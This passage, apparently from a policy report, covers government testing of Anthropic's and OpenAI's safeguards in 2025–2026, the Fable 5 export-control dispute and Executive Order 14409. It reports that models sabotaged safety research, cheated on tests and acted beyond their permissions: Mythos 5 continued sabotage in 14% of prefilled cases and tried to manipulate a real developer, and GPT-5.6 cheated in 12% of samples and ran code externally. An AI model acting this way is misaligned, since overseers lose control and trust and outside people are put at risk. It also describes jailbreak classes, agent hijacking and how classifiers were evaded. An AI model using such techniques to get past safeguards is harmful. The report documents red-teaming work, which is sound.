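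The filters on Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They were also smaller than the filters in the earlier trials and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warned that these differences might make them less robust, so the trials with volunteers gave only a rough indication of how well the released filters would work.

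### The government tests at Anthropic

CAISI and UK AISI each tested several versions of the classifiers, including versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released those models. Anthropic has not published a list of the versions or the dates of the tests.

The testers had much more access and information than an ordinary attacker. Anthropic gave them models with no, partial and full protection, so they could develop an attack on an undefended model and then adapt it to each added defence. They could also compare results with a helpful-only version to see how much detail the model's answers lost under an attack. Anthropic also shared the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, and the detailed policy on which requests the classifiers should block.

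The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, whereas a customer learns only whether a message got through. A tester who sees the score drop from, say, 0.95 to 0.80 knows that the last change helped, even though the classifier still blocked the message, and can try more changes of the same kind.

Anthropic described five kinds of weakness that the government testers found:

| Weakness | Anthropic's response |
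| --- | --- |
| Text that misled a classifier about the conversation it was checking | Patched it |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and substituted characters | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks that hid harmful material in ways tailored to Anthropic's defences | Made targeted changes to the filters |
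| Software that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

The testers found some of these weaknesses before deployment and others afterwards, but Anthropic did not say which. Readers therefore cannot tell how many remained unfixed when Claude Opus 4 was released.

Anthropic's argument for releasing the model required that universal jailbreaks be hard to find, rarely public and quickly fixed, but not that its filters be unbreakable. The company expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It could train a new classifier against a reported attack in under an hour, though testing and installing it could take days. Private jailbreaks found by government experts are compatible with this argument. The encoded attack is harder to reconcile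 with it, because Anthropic estimated that fixes requiring a new design would take weeks to months.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned system that checks the model's answer together with the user's request. The older output classifier checked the answer alone, so it could miss coded language that made sense only alongside the request. People paid to attack both systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older one and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. The comparison is uncertain because they found so few weaknesses. If the two systems were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

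A later design screens all traffic with a low-compute check on the main model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The design flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

Cunningham and colleagues attribute the discovery of the older system's weaknesses to Anthropic's own further testing. But the redesign addresses the same kinds of attack that Anthropic had credited government testers with finding four months earlier. The institutes probably contributed to the redesign, though outsiders can't tell how much.

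### Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses websites and carries out tasks for its user, sometimes while logged in to the user's accounts. CAISI received early access and used it to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. It found two previously unknown flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

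At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

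This case links a government test to a product change more directly than any other from 2024 or 2025. OpenAI named the product, described the possible harm, and gave the attack's success rate and how long the fix took. However, people were already using the agent, so this was not a pre-deployment evaluation. OpenAI did not say how long the flaws had existed, whether anyone else had exploited them, or why the security test came after the launch.

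### The tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025, two months before the launch of ChatGPT Agent, and was not tied to any single release. The safeguards had several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology and passed them to the monitor, a reasoning model that checked whether the answer was safe to show the user. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for users to ban.

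OpenAI gave the British testers helpful-only models, prototypes of these safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the monitor's chain of thought to see why it had let an answer through. OpenAI also switched off particular safeguard layers and the account-banning system for them. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built test configurations in response to the results.

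In the system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reported that four rounds of testing and repair had found seven universal attacks. The early rounds used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the updated system back to UK AISI for further testing, so the institute had not yet confirmed that the final repairs worked when the system card was published.

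Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called this the first case its writer knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI removed seven known ways of misusing the product, but it is less clear how much harder it became to find another.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, and UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's own refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor caught most of them, but one got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that this attack "is being patched", which means it published the card before fixing the flaw. CAISI also tested GPT-5's abilities and safeguards under a newly signed agreement that covered evaluations before and after deployment, but OpenAI gave no details of CAISI's findings.

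OpenAI argued that the vulnerability was less serious than it sounds, because anyone developing such an attack would trigger many alerts and eventually lose their account. In a test that gave this some support, OpenAI ran two days of its own red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement process, and reviewers banned every red-teamer who had been active. But UK AISI tested with bans switched off, so its results did not show whether a careful attacker could avoid one. An attacker might also develop part of the attack on another model, since attacks developed on o3 later worked on the agent.

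By September, UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to engineering fixes, better policy enforcement and further training of the classifiers. Some reports described gaps in the product's set-up that could let harmful material through unchecked. Testing the model alone would have missed these gaps. OpenAI did not say how many of the reported weaknesses it had fully fixed.

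### What the institutes published

Most of this information comes from the companies, which had an interest in showing that they found and fixed problems. Their accounts would probably omit a weakness they had decided not to fix. Outside praise often relies on the same accounts. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, commended OpenAI for its detailed system card and extensive outside testing, but the card gives only OpenAI's description of what the government testers found.

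Anthropic and OpenAI published their accounts on 12 September 2025. A day later, the AI Security Institute confirmed that both had given it in-depth access, including to tools and details of safeguards that were not public. On 25 September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) went slightly further, attributing "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's research and evaluations. Both notices referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. These notices make it unlikely that the companies invented or badly distorted the work, but neither institute published its own list of weaknesses or said which remained unfixed.

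UK AISI's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, runs to October 2026 and contains no separate report on these tests. The closest is a February 2026 post about an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The best independent evidence that safeguards improved comes from the AI Security Institute's trends report, which compared two systems. An expert using a publicly known weakness broke the earlier system's biological safeguards in ten minutes. Breaking the later system's safeguards took over seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute attributed this progress to additional layers of defence at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's safety training. It also found that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort a company put into them, and that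 the same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology.

The British institute's testers wrote that their universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. Anthropic had argued that many successful jailbreaks make a model less competent, and Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The institute's result suggests that skilled attackers can avoid much of this loss.

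### Cooperation and independence

The OpenAI tests suggest that testers find more flaws when they work closely with the developer. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, attacked ChatGPT Agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three weaknesses, each of which let it past only some of the defences. UK AISI, with inside information and about two months, found seven universal attacks. FAR.AI also spent 80 hours on GPT-5 without finding an attack that got past every layer of defence and still produced good answers, while UK AISI found one. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of access from those of time and skill, but testers who know the design can target its weak points from the start. Reporting flaws early also gives the company time to repair them before launch.

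As OpenAI pointed out, testers with deep access also find flaws that outsiders would struggle to find. The number of flaws they find is therefore a poor measure of how easily an ordinary criminal could get past the safeguards. The findings are still useful to the engineers, who want to find flaws before a more patient attacker does.

Working closely with developers may make testers less independent. Schwartz, discussing the 2024 agreement in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, worried that OpenAI's efforts to obtain favourable rules could undermine the purpose of the American institute. The 2025 tests raise more specific concerns. OpenAI supplied the biological questions for both institutes' tests of ChatGPT Agent, and so helped to decide what counted as a failure. A tester who has spent months advising on repairs also has a stake in the repairs looking good.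 UK AISI's favourable verdict, that OpenAI's safeguards were "substantially strengthened", first appeared in a post by OpenAI.

Sharing the attacks creates another difficulty. In capability tests the institute tries to keep its questions from the developer, but in joint work on safeguards the company has to see the attacks to defend against them. OpenAI trained and measured its monitors against UK AISI's jailbreaks, so a good score on those jailbreaks afterwards is weak evidence that the monitors would detect new ones. Some evidence suggests that such training generalises. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones, since they came from the same exercise.

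One reply is that the institutes do not certify anything. The AI Security Institute says its work has two purposes, informing governments about risks and helping developers improve security, and a tester can help developers without an auditor's independence from the company. This is a good answer as long as nobody treats the tests as an audit, but a minister or customer who hears that the government tested a product may well treat them as one.

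A successful attack is also hard to bias in the company's favour, because engineers can repeat it and see that it works. Company influence is more likely to affect what the testers test and publish. UK AISI's later record on this is encouraging. Despite working closely with OpenAI, the institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. CAISI's former director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential in May 2026, as MeriTalk reported, but the centre has published too little on American models for outsiders to judge its independence.

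An institute could keep most of the benefits of cooperation by withholding some of its attacks from the company and having staff who took no part in the repairs run the final test. If it published how long the safeguards held up before and after the repairs, readers would not have to rely on the company's account. This would take more staff, which is a bigger obstacle for CAISI than for its much larger British counterpart.

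## Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6: government testing when a release is disputed

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that British and American testers had already examined, and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. In the cases of 2024 and 2025, the developers had decided for themselves when to release a model. The main events of 2026 were:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
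| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to partners and Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 25 June | The press reports that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | The department lets a small group of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
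| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to partners, reportedly without giving it to UK AISI first |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The first users were the members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted partners that defend important software.

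The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also received the model and published its results that April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On its harder capture-the-flag tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts of up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

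Each of those tasks tests one skill, while a real break-in links many steps across many computers. The institute therefore also used "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it later gave to Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It reached step 22 on average, compared with step 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's results were still improving near the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens could probably get further.

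The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", where the target is an industrial control system. It got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is only weak evidence that it couldn't sabotage machinery. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. It drew no conclusion about whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because nobody was defending the simulated ones.

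Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer checkpoint in May. The table also includes the result for Mythos 5, which followed in June.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
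| Mythos 5, June | 6 of 10 | Not completed |

The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least this large by chance more than a third of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" is more striking, because no model had completed it before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had estimated in February that hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and that it then found Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be well ahead of even that trend.

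### The tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the public version, has extra filters for hacking, biology and some other subjects. The hacking filters use the same two-stage screening as Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers. When they block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead in most of Anthropic's products.

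Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows how much these filters mattered. In a test of attacks on part of the Firefox browser, without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full working attack in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Someone who completely bypassed Fable's filters would go from the lower success rate to the higher one.

UK AISI ran three sets of tests before the release. To assess hacking ability, it tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview. It also introduced a harder simulation, "Doing Life", with basic defences such as antivirus software on every computer. No model finished all 23 steps, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than any other model.

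Anthropic gave the institute the final version of Fable 5's hacking filters to test. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting security flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agent tasks, in which the model sometimes took several harmful steps in a row. They could not yet get the model to complete a long attack reliably. They called the testing window "compressed" and were still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

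Other results gave Anthropic more confidence. It had offered the public rewards for breaking very similar filters on Opus 4.8, and about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. An outside partner that Anthropic did not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful requests. These results are compatible with the British one, since the government experts who made progress within hours had built their own attack rather than using published jailbreaks. Anthropic said it expected the filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, and the institute partly succeeded after two or three days, close to that limit.

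The third set of tests examined the model's own conduct. The institute had more access than customers get: it could read the full chain of thought and see the probabilities of some output tokens. Mythos 5 did not sabotage the research when assigned to work on AI safety. The testers then had it continue from partway through a record in which it had already begun sabotaging the research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. The institute called this "noteworthy" but was unsure what it implied for ordinary use, where a model might never face such a situation.

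Anthropic published all of these findings on the day of release, whereas in 2024 it had disclosed only that the tests took place. It wrote that outside testers' results contribute to its launch decisions, but did not describe anything it changed or postponed because of them.

### The export controls of 12 June

The dispute began with a different jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June, three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls.

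The letter was an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, described applying such controls to AI models, and to access to them, as unprecedented. The licence requirement covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter.

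Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order. Reuters obtained a copy and reported the stated reason, which was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models (relayed by Kim, 2026, in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, praised the controls as proof that the government was taking the security risks seriously. There is a reasonable case for moving quickly, because if a bypass does open up a powerful hacking tool, foreign agencies have more time to use it the longer the product stays on sale, and the government can restore access later.

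Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the grounds for it. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It understood the bypass to consist "essentially" of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It argued that withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people over this set a standard that would halt almost every new launch in the industry. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

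Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic listed, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If this is right, a Chinese agency could already get everything the reported bypass provided from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers found, so it does not show how much further someone could have taken the technique.

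Critics objected mainly to how the government had made its decision. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that the president had signed an executive order on testing such models only ten days earlier. That order gave the Commerce Department a consultative role, and the testing process it called for did not yet exist. The Brennan Center also noted suspicions that the decision was linked to an earlier dispute. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the military's use of Claude. A federal judge later found the designation unconstitutional. Allies of the administration denied any connection between the dispute and the decision.

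### How the controls ended

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The company acknowledged that the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

On 26 June the department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. Its letter did not mention Fable 5, and it was unclear what officials had required of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Four days later a second letter ended the licence requirement. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes wording that covers "the Mythos or Fable models". Some accounts say the controls were lifted on Fable 5 alone, probably because only Fable 5 returned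 to general sale. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick explained the reversal on X by saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He cited no test result or standard that the repaired model had met, so a developer wanting to avoid the same treatment would have learned little about how strong its safeguards need to be.

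Anthropic also promised to give chosen government partners earlier access, before broad release, to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff will work with the evaluators, and it will provide computing power for their tests. These promises go further than anything NIST had disclosed about the 2024 memorandum, though they are also voluntary.

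### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the dispute. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

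About 20 partners received the model at first. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that it had agreed to this to reach a wider release sooner, but that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from everyone, including defenders.

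CAISI ran more tests during this period, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released the model two days later. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies".

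That was legally correct, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait, but in practice the company had less freedom. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval from government agencies. Lutnick had also shut down a competitor's best models less than two weeks before. OpenAI was already cooperating with the administration before then, so fear of the same treatment was probably not the only reason it agreed.

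It is hard to tell whether CAISI's findings affected the length of the delay. Altman had said in his June memo that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and OpenAI released the model exactly two weeks after the press reported the memo. A serious problem would probably have taken longer to fix. The timing would also fit a date that both sides had settled on in advance.

The British institute's work on GPT-5.6 had a clearer effect. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's account, these attacks kept working through long agent tasks such as developing an exploit and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks it had received before release. The institute expected further work to uncover similar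 ones.

UK AISI also tested the main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, for sabotage of safety research, with access to its full chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no confirmed cases of unprompted sabotage. When testers started the model partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued in about 1% of cases, far less often than Mythos 5. The model tried to cheat in 12% of samples from the hacking tests. During one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in the institute's systems.

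### Different treatment of similar weaknesses

The government's decisions do not closely follow the published test results. UK AISI had a partial jailbreak for Fable 5 at release and full universal jailbreaks for early versions of GPT-5.6. It had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was on general sale when the government acted against Fable 5.

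The two companies also set different limits on security work. OpenAI's policy lets people use GPT-5.6 to find flaws in code and debug it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, summed up the Fable jailbreak as "fix this code" and observed that such defensive work overlaps heavily with preparing an attack. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block these requests, as a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. When Amazon's researchers got past the filters, this counted as a broken safeguard, whereas GPT-5.6 might simply have answered much the same request.

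A stricter filter therefore gave the company more ways to fail, which discourages other developers from making their filters stricter. In response, Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easy it is to use, and how hard it is to find. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first of these.

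However, there are arguments for treating the models differently. If safeguards failed, Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, may have been more dangerous than GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could not carry out attacks on well-protected targets from start to finish without help. The institute had also warned that the time it needed to break Fable 5's filters was not comparable with results from its tests of other models. The administration did not make these arguments publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether they influenced it.

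### CAISI's part in the decisions

Transformer claimed that the two companies' system cards list "multiple vulnerabilities" from UK AISI and none from CAISI. The cards' contents pages broadly support this. Anthropic's card has four sections on UK AISI's tests and OpenAI's has three, while neither has a section on CAISI's tests. "Multiple vulnerabilities" fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5, for which UK AISI reported a single jailbreak that it then extended.

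Despite this contrast, CAISI may have been involved in testing both models. Anthropic said that the US government helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Axios' source described the tests of GPT-5.6. The contents page of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April, listed a section on CAISI's hacking tests. The next card had no such section, which may be because CAISI's own publications were halted in June or because CAISI found less.

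The centre's technical work seems to have had little influence on the decision on Fable 5. Transformer reported that the centre tested the model days before the shutdown and that its director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access.

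One claim in Anthropic's June announcement fits this account. The company said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say when CAISI reached this view. If it was before 12 June, officials overrode or ignored their own experts, but if it was afterwards, CAISI's tests could have helped to end the controls. CAISI has not published its opinion, so only Anthropic's description is available.

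The administration may also have had intelligence about foreign interest in the models, which would justify acting even if the safeguards were good. Testing a model cannot show who is trying to misuse it. But the published record contains no government finding that Fable 5's safeguards were unusually weak, and events began with a private company's report. For GPT-5.6, CAISI's tests were at least part of the official process, because the wider release came after them. The public record does not show what CAISI would have had to find to stop that release.

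### Models that outsiders tested but the public could not use

A developer can keep a model from the public and still let a government test it, as happened with the Mythos models. UK AISI published detailed results on Mythos Preview when only selected partners could use it. It was also able to test Mythos 5 while the model was restricted to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The testers needed access and enough time, and it made little practical difference to them that the model was not on sale.

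Such tests can also reveal behaviour that matters to the few people who use the model. In late July the institute ran seven models, including Mythos 5, through 122 attempts at attacks on simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the attempts. In one case Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, went outside the exercise and tried to manipulate a real software developer into accepting its code. The developer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. The institute said its set-up did not reflect commercial use, but a partner or employee who gives the model similar freedom would want to know about this behaviour.

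Anthropic acknowledged failures in security and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside hacking tests while it tightened its controls. On 1 September it released Mythos 5.1 to partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to UK AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the newspaper's statement that this was the first major model the institute had not received before launch. That is doubtful, since Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without giving it to the institute first.

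Anthropic did not explain the decision. The pause in testing is one possible reason, though it would not explain why American testers had access. According to the Financial Times, British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. The British government played the matter down, noting that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the omission a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory.

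The institute at least knew that Mythos 5.1 existed, because Anthropic had announced it. Anthropic had also announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the models that the Commerce Department restricted in June. The department's letter named those two models and did not mention successors. The America First Policy Institute cited reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos late that month, while the controls were still in force, and that the controls did not cover it.

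## The 2026 executive order and its classified testing framework

Before June 2026, the US government tested unreleased models under CAISI's agreements with individual developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, added a second arrangement, led by security agencies, that covers only models with advanced hacking ability. He signed it two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers take part voluntarily. The test is classified, and the administration has refused to publish the rules.

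Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that an earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model; the final order allows up to 30 days.

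Thirty days is enough for UK AISI's standard round of tests and perhaps for part of a full round. Ninety days would have left time for trials with human users. But leading developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so a competitor could have overtaken a model before its 90-day review ended.

### How the order works

Section 3 of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. These were the Treasury, the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

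For a developer that takes part, the process has four steps:

1. The developer approaches the government about a model that is still under development.
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability on the classified benchmark. If it reaches a threshold, the model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
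4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The NSA's director makes the determination in the second step, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is consulted on the design of the benchmark but is not listed among those consulted on the determination.

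The order's text places the 30-day period before trusted partners receive the model, though press accounts often describe it as a review before public release. A review tied to public release would not have covered Mythos Preview, which went to partners and never to the public.

The order does not specify what officials should do with the model during the 30 days. They will already have measured its hacking ability to determine whether the order covers it. They could test its safeguards, or use it to look for flaws in the government's own computers. The order also attaches no consequence to a bad result, so the developer can release the model after the 30 days whatever the testers find.

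The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the order as written would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI's agreements with developers still allow it to test for such abilities.

### Confidentiality and the clause on licensing

Government access to a covered model is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Most of these protect the developer against hackers, disloyal officials and leaks of trade secrets. The requirement on use may matter most, since the NSA might want to use a model that is good at hacking in its own operations. The order leaves the framework to determine whether the agency may do so. Nondisclosure terms could also prevent testers from publishing their findings.

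Under another clause, section 3 cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because officials keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days later. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer that felt pressured to take part could not sue under the licensing clause.

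Lawyers expected this pressure from the start. A commentary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, suggested that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) thought the framework could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 later that month supports the first prediction, since no rule required the delay.

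### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo, which relayed the story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who gave the instruction. The centre could still test models and share its results inside the government.

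The Journal's sources described a contest over who would review the most powerful models. They saw the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials believed it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

The pause has a plausible security reason. If CAISI published a model's scores on hacking tests similar to the classified ones, outsiders could estimate where the threshold lay and which models had passed it. But CAISI had not published a separate report on an American model since its o1 report in December 2024, so the pause mainly threatened its reports on Chinese models.

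Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made this part of his objection in a letter sent on 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, and for reporting security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid them. He also argued that open findings help other researchers. Budd supported a role for the NSA alongside CAISI. He asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow them to withhold dangerous details.

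There is no public evidence that Budd's letter helped CAISI publish its two July assessments of Chinese models, though it may have. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

### The framework that officials finished but did not publish

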